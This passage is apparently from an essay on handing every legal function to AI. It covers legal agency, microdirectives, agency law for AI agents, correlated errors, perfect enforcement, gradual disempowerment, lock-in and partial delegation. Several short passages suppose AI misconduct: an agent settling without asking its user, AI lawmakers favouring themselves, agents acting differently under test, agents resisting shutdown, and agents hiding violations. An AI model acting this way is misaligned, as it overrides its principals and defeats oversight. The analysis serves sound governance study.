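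Hart's warning about the slaughterhouse concerns bad results, which the legal paradise rules out by assuming that the shepherd is good. His word "deplorably" suggests that he disliked the society even if nobody came to harm, though he gave no argument for this. Full delegation also needn't turn people into sheep in his sense. The tenant would have to know the repair rule, but she could think it fair, keep to her side of it and criticise landlords who ignore it, all without signing anything or suing anyone.

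### Treating people as responsible agents

Fuller and Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher at New York University, supply the argument that Hart left out. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, his 1958 reply to Hart, Fuller argued that nobody can create law without respecting an internal "morality of order". *The Morality of Law* (1964) set out eight requirements for this. Rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials should follow them. Fuller thought that anyone who governs by rules is committed to seeing people as responsible agents who can understand a rule, follow it and answer for breaking it. On this view, a secret or retroactive law insults people as well as inconveniencing them.

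Fuller later contrasted law with managerial direction. A manager gives instructions to serve the organisation's purposes, while law mainly gives people a framework for pursuing their own. A manager may tell a warehouse worker why he must move the blue crates before the red ones, but does not owe him an explanation.

In *How Law Protects Dignity* (2012), Waldron points out that most law works without any official applying it. For example, a landlord reads that he must make repairs "within a reasonable time", thinks about the weather and his tenant's small daughter, and calls a plumber. Waldron argues that law respects people's dignity by relying on them to apply its norms to themselves. Elsewhere, in discussing hearings, he argues that deciding how a rule applies to a person differs from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house because the person has her own view of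 what she did.

Fuller's and Waldron's arguments are about how a ruler should treat the people he governs by rules. It is less clear that they give people a reason to keep doing legal work once something else can do it. A host who carries a guest's suitcase doesn't imply that she is too weak to carry it. But if he refuses ever to let her carry it, she may reasonably wonder what he thinks of her. Similarly, the arguments are much stronger against a system that forbids people to do their own legal work than against one that offers to do it for them.

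### An instruction for every moment

*The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) describes a kind of law that would leave people little legal reasoning to do. Casey and Niblett expected legislators to set complex goals and machines to translate these into a vast catalogue of simple commands, or "microdirectives", covering every situation. Their best-known example, quoted in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (Günther, 2026), is a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The driver doesn't need to look up the law or consider what would be reasonable. In Casey and Niblett's words, she "just obeys a simple directive."

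In the eviction case, the landlord might get a message on a cold Tuesday telling him to lend his tenant two heaters by six o'clock and have the boiler working by noon on Friday. If he misses the Friday deadline, she gets a message telling her to withhold a fifth of that week's rent. The dispute never lasts long enough for anyone to have to argue about seven weeks.

These messages do well on several of Fuller's requirements because they arrive in time, they are clear, and the landlord can comply with them. The standard "a reasonable time" is much harder to follow. Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat, two law professors who favour tailoring law to individuals, also ask why law should ignore the differences between people when medicine works better if the doctor knows the patient.

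But the messages are much closer to managerial direction than to law as Fuller understood it. The landlord learns what to do by Friday, but nothing that would help him when the lift breaks on Saturday. He could obey every message for thirty years without learning that he owes his tenants a decent home. Of the five parts of legal agency, microdirectives do most damage to self-guidance, because this landlord just follows the messages on his phone, while Waldron's landlord thinks about his tenant and the weather before he acts.

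Günther, a legal philosopher at Goethe University Frankfurt, shares Weber's worry that people would no longer have rules in common, and adds that each citizen would face the state alone, knowing only her own directives. He also thinks citizens should be able both to make the law and to be subject to it, giving and asking for reasons in each role. Under microdirectives, the system uses them as a source of data when it makes a rule and treats them as automatons when it applies one.

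The system could fairly easily address his worry about isolation by publishing every directive with the names removed. It could also explain the directives, and a landlord who asked why he must lend two heaters might learn more about housing law from the answer than from any statute. But he would have no reason to ask, since obeying is always safe and requires no thought. People would still be free to learn the law, though over time probably only the curious would know it.

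People already follow many laws without thinking, such as when an employer deducts tax from their wages. Günther accepts some automation too, including cars that won't start for a drunk driver, and says the question is one of degree. He observes that even a traffic light relies on a rule that somebody had to teach every child who stops at it. Systems that make disobedience impossible also raise a problem of collective control, but even a landlord who is free to ignore his messages has lost most of his reason to learn their purpose.

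### The case for giving it up

Many people would not miss their legal agency. Most of them find law a burden and use very little of the agency they have. *Global Insights on Access to Justice* (2019), a World Justice Project survey of 101 countries, found that about half of respondents had faced a legal problem in the previous two years, but only 17% of those had taken it to a court or any other third party.

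People often use their legal powers without knowing what they are doing. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to 90 online software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement. Someone who clicks "I agree" without reading the terms has exercised a legal power, but calling her a "private legislator" overstates her role.

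Rich people have delegated their legal affairs for centuries so that they can do things they enjoy more, and nobody pities them for their lost agency. It therefore seems harsh to tell a tenant with two jobs that filing her own defence would be good for her. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes a newspaper article in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, asks readers to "imagine everyone has a superintelligent lawyer", which he thinks would make justice fairer and more efficient.

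The argument that acting legally is a burden is strong, but much of the burden comes from bad forms, high prices and obscure drafting. AI could relieve a tenant of these and still leave the decision to her. It can read a forty-page lease in a second and tell her that clause 19 lets the landlord raise the rent in March. Agreeing or refusing then takes her a minute, so full delegation would save her little more time than a good assistant would. Full delegation could also spare her some distress, since the decision can be the worst part for a person facing eviction. That is a good reason to let her hand over her own case, but not to make everyone else hand over theirs.

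The low rate of litigation also understates the importance of the power to sue, because that power can affect behaviour even when nobody uses it. Landlords, for example, mend boilers partly because their tenants could sue. But this effect doesn't require tenants to hold the power themselves. An AI agent that could sue on a tenant's behalf would give the landlord at least as much reason to make repairs, and probably more.

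The comparison with rich clients does not support giving up legal agency, because those clients delegate legal work but keep power over it. A client decides what her lawyer should try to achieve, and she can refuse his advice or dismiss him. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers leave the decision to settle a case with the client, even if the lawyer thinks her choice is foolish. Wealthy people would not hire a lawyer they could neither overrule nor dismiss.

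Zuckerberg's example supports the same conclusion, because he describes the superintelligent lawyer as a way of empowering people. Rinehart doubts that it would work soon. He cites research that lawyers' advantage comes mainly from handling procedures and institutional relationships, and notes that a human lawyer must still file the motion. Full delegation would remove that requirement, but it would also remove the client's right to say no, which the rich would fight to keep.

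### Two tenants with the same settlement

Suppose two tenants in the same building, Ruth and Carla, owe the same rent and have the same broken boiler. Ruth tells her AI agent to ask for time to pay, press the claim about the heating and show her any offer. The landlord offers to let her pay the arrears over eight months and to write off three weeks' rent if she drops the claim. She thinks it over and accepts. Carla's AI agent agrees to the same terms overnight without asking her, and she reads about them in the morning.

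The common law of agency, which governs people who act for others, treats the two cases very differently. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) both start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. An agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. Control means that throughout the relationship the principal can assess the agent's work, give instructions and end the arrangement.

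An agent can have authority without detailed instructions. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant at three in the afternoon to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, without saying how. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although another would have charged $100. He probably has implied authority to do so, because he can reasonably believe that his boss would consent. If Carla had told her agent to "sort out my arrears", it could reasonably have agreed a payment plan, but it is much less clear that it could have given up her claim about the heating.

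An agent that is unsure what the principal wants must interpret her instructions reasonably and may have to ask her. Kolt adds that the agent must keep her informed, including of facts it knows she would want. A landlord's offer is surely such a fact. If Carla's agent had no authority to make the deal, and she had not led the landlord to believe it did, she would still have a choice, but only after the deal was made. She could normally refuse to be bound, or she could ratify the settlement, which means accepting it afterwards.

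Full delegation takes that choice away. Carla's agent is then not an agent in the legal sense, because she doesn't control it. It is closer to a guardian, whom a court appoints to manage the affairs of an adult who can't manage them herself. However kind or good with money a guardian may be, a court needs evidence of incapacity before appointing one, and full delegation would in effect put everybody under guardianship without that evidence. The judge asks whether a woman can understand and make decisions, even if her accountant would make better ones. A supporter of full delegation could argue that everybody is incapable compared with a superintelligent system, but guardianship has never depended on that kind of comparison.

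Agency law also imposes a duty of loyalty. An agent may not profit secretly from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with her or misuse her confidential information. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, and is more concerned that profit-making companies build them. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer uses settings the user never sees to make it favour retailers that share their revenue. Christina Lee, a law professor whose work the article summarises, calls such developers "shadow principals".

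If one company supplied both the landlord's agent and the tenants' agents, and earned a fee for every quick settlement, Ruth and Carla would both have reason to worry. Ruth could at least ask why she should drop a good claim. That would protect her only modestly, because people often can't tell whether an expert has served them well, even afterwards. In a legal paradise the agents would be loyal, so she wouldn't need this protection. Even then, Ruth would have decided for herself to drop her claim, whereas Carla's agent would have made that decision for her.

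Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to apply agency law directly to software, and instead use it as a list of problems for engineers to solve. This makes sense for rules that work by influencing the agent. A human agent behaves better because he fears losing the job, and a program may not fear anything. But the principal holds the power to dismiss an agent, and it is useful to her whether or not the agent minds. Desai and Riedl also propose that AI agents explain a plan before carrying it out, so that the user can correct it. Under full delegation, Carla could read the plan but not change it.

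Practical pressure currently favours Ruth's arrangement. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* warns of disputes in which no one can explain what an agent agreed to or on whose authority. A 2026 US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require consumers' agents to operate under permissions that are limited in scope and revocable by the user. Under such a permission, Ruth could let her agent buy bread and renew her insurance without asking, while keeping the lease for herself. Having to approve each bread purchase would not add to her legal agency.

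### Skills that fade without use

Ruth's choice is worth much less if she can't understand the offer. Günther argues that people who no longer need to judge what a rule requires may suffer "moral atrophy", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. He has no measurements of this, and the best recent measurements of deskilling come from other kinds of work.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study was observational, so changes in workload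 or in the patients could explain some of the fall.

AI can also keep people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant barely saved them any time. Those who asked it to explain things did much better than those who just let it write the code.

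Neither study is about law, and a quiz taken straight after a task can't show what happens over years. The programming study may be the closer parallel, because most tenants have no legal skill to lose. But they have more general abilities that they practise through legal acts, such as reading a document sceptically, bargaining, and admitting that the other side has a point. If the pattern carries over, an agent that explained clause 19 to Ruth and let her decide would harm these abilities less than one that settled everything overnight.

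A supporter of full delegation can compare legal skill to shoeing horses, which hardly anyone can do now and hardly anyone needs to. The comparison holds for drafting a defence or calculating arrears, but it is less convincing for the ability to tell whether a rule is fair. A driver notices when a car breaks down, but a tenant who has never had to think about housing law might live with a bad rule for years and assume that it was normal.

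### Juries, protests and test cases

Some legal activity teaches people things they would not learn alone. Writing about American democracy in 1835, Alexis de Tocqueville described the jury as a free school that is always open. He was sure that serving on a jury was good for the jurors, though he was not certain that juries were good for the parties to a case.

There is some evidence that jury service makes people more active citizens. In *The Jury and Democracy* (2010), Gastil, Deess, Weiser and Simmons matched American court records with voting records and found that people who had rarely voted before were more likely to vote after serving on a criminal jury. Civil juries mostly had no such effect. Courts call jurors more or less at random, so it is unlikely that only keen citizens served on the criminal juries. But this benefit reaches few people. Few Americans ever serve on a jury, since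 most defendants plead guilty, and many countries have no juries.

Protest can teach more people at once. In December 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began a boycott of the city's segregated buses that lasted over a year, while four women brought the court case that ended the segregation. During that year the protesters learned to run car pools, raise money and hold a movement together, and many used those skills in later campaigns. A perfect AI court would have reached the same ruling in an afternoon, or would never have allowed segregated buses. Nobody would wish the injustice back for the sake of these skills, but people would not have learned them from the court's ruling alone.

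The rule that protects the boiler tenant may exist partly because earlier tenants fought eviction in court. In 1966 tenants of Clifton Terrace, an apartment complex in Washington, withheld their rent, and the landlord sued to evict them. They offered to prove about 1,500 violations of the housing regulations. The trial court refused to hear the evidence because, under the old law, a tenant owed rent whatever state her home was in. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled for the tenants in *Javins v. First National Realty*, holding that a lease of city housing includes the landlord's promise to keep it fit to live in. Most American states now have a similar rule.

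A loyal agent might well have prevented that case. Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that parties who are often in court, such as large landlords, can settle the cases that might set a bad precedent for them. Such an offer will usually be good for the individual tenant, and an agent loyal to her rather than to tenants in general should advise her to take it. Ruth could turn the offer down because she is angry and wants the rule changed for everyone on the staircase. Carla's agent would take it unless it had evidence that she cared about changing the rule for others, and she may not have known this herself until the landlord made the offer.

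An AI legislature could discover that housing law was unfair without test cases. It could examine every repair record in the country and change the rule in a week, which is far better than waiting for some tenants to risk their homes. That would deal with the result, but it wouldn't replace the tenants' own part in deciding what counts as a grievance, which is separate from the equal say that a vote gives them. In 1966, the law did not accept damp and broken heating as reasons to withhold rent. The tenants insisted that it should, and they had to persuade people who did not yet agree.

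People learn to argue, compromise and lose gracefully in trade unions, allotment societies and amateur football clubs, as well as through law. If legal agency mattered only as civic training, a society could replace it with more participation in groups like these.

### Law as a pastime

People might still do legal activities for enjoyment after handing all legal decisions to AI. They could hold mock trials, draft constitutions for imaginary countries and argue in the pub about the repair table. People still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s.

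A chess player can really win a game that changes nothing outside it, but most legal acts consist in changing somebody's rights or duties. If someone writes a will and the AI system distributes her property without regard to it, she has only stated her wishes. Practising law as a pastime would preserve some of her knowledge of the law and perhaps her skill in arguing about it, but it would not restore her legal powers or her part in changing the law.

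A more ambitious version would let the pastime affect the law. The AI legislature could ask a citizens' jury whether ten days is the right limit for heating repairs, and adopt its answer. If the system adopted the answer only when it had already reached the same one, the jury would have no influence. If it also adopted a jury's answer of ten days when it rated twelve slightly better, the jurors would have real legal agency and the delegation would no longer be full. Society would have to accept slightly worse repair limits in return, and it could decide how much worse to let them get.

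Mock trials might still preserve enough legal skill for a society to take its courts back from AI if it had to.

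## Power and dependence when one kind of system holds every legal function

A society would want its courts back only if something had gone wrong with the AI systems that ran them. The completeness premise is that people can safely hand over everything. This is true only if the systems decide well at first, something detects when a system later starts to go wrong, and people can act on the warning.

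### How separated powers check each other

Most constitutions set up a legislature to make law, courts to apply it and an executive to enforce it. The French philosopher Montesquieu argued in 1748 that a ruler who held all these powers could make tyrannical laws and then carry them out tyrannically. Forty years later James Madison, defending the proposed US Constitution, argued that the people in each branch also need personal motives to resist the others, because dividing the powers on paper is not enough.

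During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, a US public health agency banned many evictions. Landlords sued, and in August 2021 the Supreme Court ended the ban because the agency had almost certainly exceeded its powers. Congress could have passed a new ban but did not. The ruling was bad for many tenants, but it stopped an agency from making law that only the legislature could make.

Under full delegation, a society could still have three branches of government, each with its own AI system. But Kolt expects developers to build most legal agents on a handful of base models (large general models that underlie specialised products), because the leading models perform noticeably better than the rest. An agent that drafts statutes and an agent that writes judgments could then share the same legal values and quirks, which Kolt calls a "legal monoculture".

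Suppose the AI legislature words its repair table badly, so that a landlord complies if a plumber "attends to the fault" within ten days. If the plumber looks at the boiler and leaves, a human judge would probably rule that he had not attended to the fault. A court built on the same model as the legislature might read the phrase as the legislature did, and so might the enforcement system.

Kolt also points out that AI systems that make or enforce law must follow it themselves, so they could write rules in their own favour. An agent might, for instance, draft lenient cryptocurrency regulations to make its own online transactions easier. His real example is the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide its model Claude. Its listed authors are five employees and several Claude models, which often supplied first drafts. This case is much milder because the employees invited the help and could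 presumably reject any draft they disliked, whereas an AI legislature would have nobody to reject its drafts.

### Errors that arrive together

Sharing a model also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose AI courts decide n cases, each with a probability p of being wrong, and the errors in any two cases have a correlation r. If r is 0, a mistake in one case makes a mistake in another no more likely. If r is 1, the cases are all right or all wrong together. The variance of the share of cases decided wrongly is:

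p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The square root of this is the standard deviation, which measures how far the share typically differs from its average. The table shows the standard deviation for 10,000 cases and an error rate of 5%. All these numbers are invented.

| Correlation between errors | Average number of wrong decisions | Standard deviation, percentage points | Standard deviation, cases |
|---|---|---|---|
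| 0 | 500 | 0.2 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 2.2 | 219 |
| 0.3 | 500 | 12 | 1,194 |

The average error rate is the same in every row, so a court's long-run error rate doesn't reveal the danger. The bottom row could describe a court that decides 10,000 cases a year and gets new software every year. Nine versions in ten get 1% of cases wrong, and the other gets 41% wrong. In most years the court makes about 100 mistakes and looks excellent, but in a bad year it makes about 4,100.

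Correlated errors also weaken checks. Suppose an eviction goes ahead only if the court and the enforcement system both approve it, and each wrongly approves the eviction of 5% of the tenants who should stay. If their errors are independent, about 25 of every 10,000 such tenants are wrongly evicted. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the number rises to about 168.

Human judges make correlated errors too. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argues that a human judge's mistakes stay contained while an AI judge's mistakes spread with the system, but she cites Volokh's observation that many human prejudices are systemic. Kolt gives good reasons to expect errors to be more correlated among AI courts, though he doesn't estimate how correlated they would be. Still, 4,100 similar mistakes are easier to spot than 500 scattered ones, and a single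 repair might correct them all. However, an auditor built on the same model might not recognise them as mistakes.

One remedy is to use several competing systems, which works best if their errors are unrelated. If four such systems each decided a quarter of the cases, the standard deviation in the bottom row would fall from 12 points to 6. Volokh's idea of having independently designed programs vote on disputed facts relies on the same principle. But companies that train their models on much the same texts will probably produce models with some of the same faults, so systems from four different companies may not be independent.

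Buyers may also all choose the cheapest or most accurate model, and a court that picked a slightly worse one for variety would make more mistakes in an ordinary year. Re and Solow-Niederman think the most promising response to AI adjudication is for government to do more to shape the market for it. For example, a government could pay for a public system that competes with the private ones. Under full delegation, though, AI systems would make that purchase too.

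### Rules that people cannot follow

Kolt describes four ways AI lawmaking could damage the rule of law: by making laws less stable, harder to understand, harder to comply with, or less general and public.

- New rules might appear so quickly that people could not know what the law was at any given time.
- AI judges might reason in ways, or even in languages, that humans could not understand, so nobody could work out a clear standard from their judgments.
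- The law might demand precautions that no human could take, such as monitoring a boiler for thousands of possible faults.
- Rules might adapt to each situation in real time. Kolt argues that such rules would not be law at all, only arbitrary power.

None of this is inevitable. An AI legislature could publish its changes once a year in language that any landlord can read. Kolt also accepts that AI might make law more consistent. But human lawmakers meet some of these requirements without trying, because they work slowly and write for other humans. An AI legislature would meet them only if someone built them in and the legislature never removed them.

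### Perfect enforcement

Officials miss most minor offences because they lack the time and information to pursue them. Kolt thinks AI could bring "perfect enforcement", in which a system detects and punishes even the smallest breach.

Someone would first have to define exactly what counts as a breach, which is hard even for a speed limit. Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of programmers automated the enforcement of New York speed limits. For the same driving, programs meant to enforce the letter of the law issued an average of 498 tickets, while those meant to enforce its intent issued an average of 1.5. The programmers had to decide, among other things, whether to punish very small excesses and whether to count several violations close together as one.

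Kolt worries mainly that perfect enforcement would end civil disobedience. It might also stop people from challenging a law in court, because they would be penalized before anyone heard their case. The tenants of Clifton Terrace withheld their rent in 1966, when the law did not allow it, and won four years later. An enforcement system that cancelled their door codes on the day the rent was due might have prevented their case.

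But the same tenants were living with about 1,500 alleged violations of the housing regulations. If a machine had enforced those regulations perfectly, the landlord would have had to repair the building long before anyone thought of a rent strike. Kolt says that perfect enforcement would probably worsen people's relationship with law, which seems too general. Perfect enforcement would help people whose rights officials neglect and hurt people who live under unjust laws. A society can't easily separate the two kinds of law in advance, and disobedience is one way it finds out which laws are unjust.

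Perfect enforcement would also give great power to whoever controlled the system. A company could have its agents overlook the laws that cost it money, and an authoritarian government could use its agents against dissidents. Kolt adds that if people lost control of the agents, the agents might enforce the law in new and unpredictable ways.

### How sensible handovers add up

People can lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and obedience. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they can refuse to act. In October 1989, East German security forces gathered in Leipzig but did not fire on some 70,000 protesters, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. People don't always refuse, and Chinese soldiers had fired on protesters in Beijing that June, but an automated police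 force might never refuse.

The paper expects AI to move from drafting contracts and analysing legal documents to drafting legislation, interpreting it and perhaps deciding cases. In housing law, this might happen as follows:

1. Tenants use AI to write their defences, so many more of them contest their evictions.
2. The overloaded court has AI draft its judgments, and the judges approve nearly all of them.
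3. Since AI can handle more detail, the legislature has it write longer and more precise repair rules. Tenants and landlords can no longer follow these rules without AI.
4. Politicians ask AI which rules to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. They still vote, but they need more AI to check the advice.
5. Human approval is now the slowest part of the process and seldom changes anything, so the government abolishes it.

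Each of these steps solves a real problem, and anyone who opposed one would seem to be defending delay or error. States would also have strong reasons to continue. They compete with other states, AI administration should be cheaper, and AI officials, if the state can control them, don't take bribes or build their own power. By the end, the tenant can deal with the law only through an AI agent, although nobody voted for full delegation.

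*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that a state would have less reason to listen to its citizens if it raised most of its money by taxing AI companies. It would resemble "rentier states", which depend less on their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue. The comparison is imperfect, since Norway has huge oil revenues and is still a democracy, although it was already one when it found the oil.

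Other institutions might not correct the problem. If AI took most jobs and the state paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend less on the market and more on the state. The paper offers plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons, but it does not measure whether any legal system is moving in this direction. AI could also make law easier to understand, if governments used it to simplify statutes rather than lengthen them.

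On this argument, people could lose their influence over the legal system as a whole even if every AI system in it followed its instructions exactly. Showing that the AI judge decides evictions well is therefore not enough to show that the overall arrangement is safe.

### Values that change with the courts

People might not object to losing this influence, because automation could change what they want from the law. Re and Solow-Niederman distinguish "equitable justice", in which a judge uses discretion and moral judgement, from "codified justice", which favours standardisation. AI suits codified justice because it is cheap and at least looks impartial. Re and Solow-Niederman expect that as courts use AI more, people will value standardisation more, which will make further automation more attractive. They also expect AI adjudication to make the legal system harder to understand and more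 data-dependent, alienating and disillusioning.

Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the idea with video refereeing in football. Video generally settles whether a goal has been scored, but it is only advisory on penalties and sendings-off, where the referee has traditionally decided what is fair as well as what the rule says. Once spectators can rewatch a tackle in slow motion, though, they may start to expect one correct answer on those decisions too.

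A change in values isn't necessarily a loss. American federal courts adopted sentencing guidelines in the 1980s, with no influence from AI, because many people thought judges' discretion had become unfair. But if automated courts changed what people value, public satisfaction would be a poor safety check. After thirty years, people might rate these courts highly because living with them had led people to care most about consistency. Crootof adds that fewer people may want to be judges if the job comes to look like applying rules by rote, and those who do apply may be less inclined to question a machine.

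### Lock-in

Crootof calls her main concern "technological-legal lock-in". Rules and procedures become harder to change once officials turn them into software. Replacing the software costs money, departments get used to it, and companies that benefit from it lobby to keep it. The result could be a "technological deep state" that obstructs a newly elected government's policies. People may also stop noticing that anyone chose the rules. She compares this with American towns that built highways and railway lines in ways that kept Black and white residents apart. The segregation remains, but people now often attribute it to residents' own choices.

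Human judges change with experience, and younger judges eventually replace them. Software changes only if someone updates it, so Crootof recommends regular retraining, a planned expiry date and a budget for both. She accepts that a society may want to lock in some rules to guard against later temptation.

She was writing in 2019 about courts that combine humans and AI, though she thinks the problem is at least as serious in courts without humans. The technical part of her argument is out of date, because a court can now give a language model a new repair rule in plain English and have it apply the rule that afternoon. But someone still has to want the change and be able to order it, so the political part of her argument still holds.

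Crootof fears that law will stop changing and Kolt fears that it will change too fast, but both could be right about the same system. An AI legislature might revise how long landlords have to make repairs every night, yet never reconsider how much weight it gives to tenants' comfort, because it acquired that value in training.

Human institutions entrench themselves too. The rule that the Clifton Terrace tenants overturned had lasted for generations. Kolt compares AI agents to corporations, which gained legal recognition and then used their power to shape the law, sometimes against the public interest. A supporter of full delegation could reasonably argue that an AI legislature with no donors and no seats to defend would be easier to reform than a human one.

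This reply shows that human control doesn't guarantee change, but human entrenchment has some natural limits. Judges retire and die, which keeps the bench in what Re and Solow-Niederman call "a constant state of generational flux". Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. An AI system need not die, and it doesn't need human cooperation if AI systems do all the enforcing.

### What it would take to revoke the delegation

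Most of these risks would be easier to accept if people could end the delegation whenever they liked. To keep that option, they would need enough people who understood the law, a body entitled to revoke the delegation, and AI systems that would comply.

Legal skills fade without use, so a country that wanted people to be able to take over from AI would have to pay them to practise law even when their work wasn't needed. It might still have too few. If cheap AI courts heard five times as many cases as human courts once did, restoring every former judge's post would leave about four in five cases undecided. People would have to simplify the law as well as relearn it, while tenants and landlords waited for their disputes to be decided.

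Under strict full delegation, no human body could revoke anything. A society might make an exception for an elected assembly whose only power was to end the delegation. The assembly would need its own sources of information, since it could hardly rely on reports from the systems it was assessing. It would also need its own court, because if it voted to end the delegation and a company that profited from the system claimed the vote was invalid, every existing court would be one of the AI systems the vote was meant to remove.

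To take legal decisions back from AI, people would need the systems to stop making them. Kolt doubts that the threat of punishment would deter AI agents, whose motives may be very unlike ours, and he thinks people may be unable to disable agents more capable than themselves.

A country could rehearse by switching off its AI courts for a week every year. This would be a good test of whether people could still run a court and whether the assembly could act. It would reveal less about the AI systems. Kolt notes that AI agents often recognise a test and behave differently in it, and a system that knew the shutdown was temporary would have little reason to resist it.

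### AI that obeys the law

A system that reliably obeyed the law would also obey a lawful order to stop. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. Hernandez Delgado (2025) critically examines the proposal's central legal idea, that agents could have legal duties without becoming legal persons, in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before governments give power to AI agents, they must verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to. A law-following enforcement agent would refuse to evict a tenant without a court order, as an honest bailiff would.

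*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider field called legal alignment. Researchers could make AI systems comply with legal rules, adapt methods of legal interpretation to help them handle situations their instructions don't cover, and borrow legal concepts to make them more reliable and trustworthy. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" on good behaviour, not a complete solution.

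The work is at an early stage, and O'Keefe and colleagues call their proposal only a first step. In his article on superintelligence, Kolt reports that Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not list compliance with the law among its "hard constraints", although Anthropic's chief executive has said that such documents could have a special section that takes precedence.

Obeying the law may also not be enough. Kolt cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines an AI given all the world's financial data and laws, and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find loopholes that humans would never notice. Kolt therefore prefers agents that accept legal rules as standards for their own conduct, as Hart thought citizens in a healthy society do. He considers it an open question whether anyone can build them. An agent might also learn to avoid obvious violations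 while committing ones that people can't detect.

Kolt and colleagues want AI to follow the law mainly because law comes from public and accountable institutions. Under full delegation, AI systems would also write the law, so they would be following their own rules. Kolt calls this approach "dizzyingly circular". An AI legislature could lawfully repeal the assembly's power to end the delegation, and every law-abiding AI system would then respect the repeal.

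To prevent this, a constitution could allow only people to change the assembly's power. People would then keep at least one legal decision for themselves, and they would need to know a good deal of law to make it well.

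## Partial delegation: which decisions people might keep

A society could keep only one legal decision, whether to end the delegation, but most proposals for AI in law leave people many more. If AI did the repetitive work and humans kept the decisions that most need them, a society might get most of the gains without most of the risks. The completeness premise, that handing over every decision safely brings the largest gains, would then be false.

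People could divide the work by stakes, function, stage or consent, and each choice would give the eviction case a different judge.

| Dividing line | Who decides whether the tenant must leave | Who decides what "a reasonable time" means |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes: AI takes small cases | A human if losing a home counts as a high stake, AI if only the sum owed counts | The same judge |
| Function: people make law, AI applies it | AI | A human legislature or court |
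| Stage: AI decides first, a human hears appeals | AI, unless someone appeals | AI, unless someone appeals |
| Consent: the parties choose | The judge both sides chose | The same judge |

### Small claims for machines, prison for people

If decisions were divided by stakes, AI would decide parking fines and unpaid invoices, and humans would keep murder trials, because a court can't give back ten years in prison the way it can order a refund.

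A tenant who owes two months' rent, perhaps $2,400, has a small case by value, but she could lose her home. How much that would hurt her depends on facts that emerge only when someone looks at the file, such as whether she can move in with her sister or would have to take her daughter out of school. A court that uses the sum at stake to decide which cases go to AI will therefore send it some very serious ones.

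Reserving the gravest cases for humans is also odd if AI is the more accurate judge, since a hospital would not save its weaker surgeon for heart operations. It makes sense if humans are there for a reason other than accuracy, as with jurors, who judge as people who could themselves stand trial. It also makes sense while nobody knows how reliable the AI is, but then the choice of which cases to reserve should change as evidence comes in.

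### Nay's division between making law and applying it

John Nay, a researcher on law and AI, would reserve the setting of new legal precedent for humans, and he defines this broadly enough to include issuing regulations, publishing judicial opinions and enforcing the law. He wants AI systems to learn what a society values from its laws, because he thinks democratic law is the best available record of those values. Law can serve as that record only if people write it. Nay is mainly concerned with how AI agents should behave, but on his definition a human would probably still write the judgment in the tenant's case.

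A looser version would let AI decide cases as long as people wrote the rules and answered any legal questions the rules left open. The AI court could find that the heating was off for seven weeks, then ask a human court whether a shortage of spare parts excuses the delay. A human judge would answer once, after hearing from landlords and tenants, and the AI would apply her answer to several thousand cases. National courts in the European Union do something similar when they refer a question about EU law to the Court of Justice and then decide the case themselves.

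This would use human time well, but it relies on the AI to detect open questions. If the system classifies missing parts as plainly covered by the statute, it won't refer the question, and its decisions will fix the meaning of "a reasonable time" as firmly as any precedent. Human judges could look for missed questions by reading a random sample of the cases the system didn't refer. Nay accepts that researchers still have to work out where AI stops being a tool and starts to play a substantive part in making law.

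### Too few appeals or too many

Legal decisions could be divided by stage, so that AI decides every case first and the loser gets a human hearing on request. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on the due process that American courts require.

For the tenant, this works if she appeals. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. If tenants appealed as rarely, a human judge would hardly ever review an eviction.

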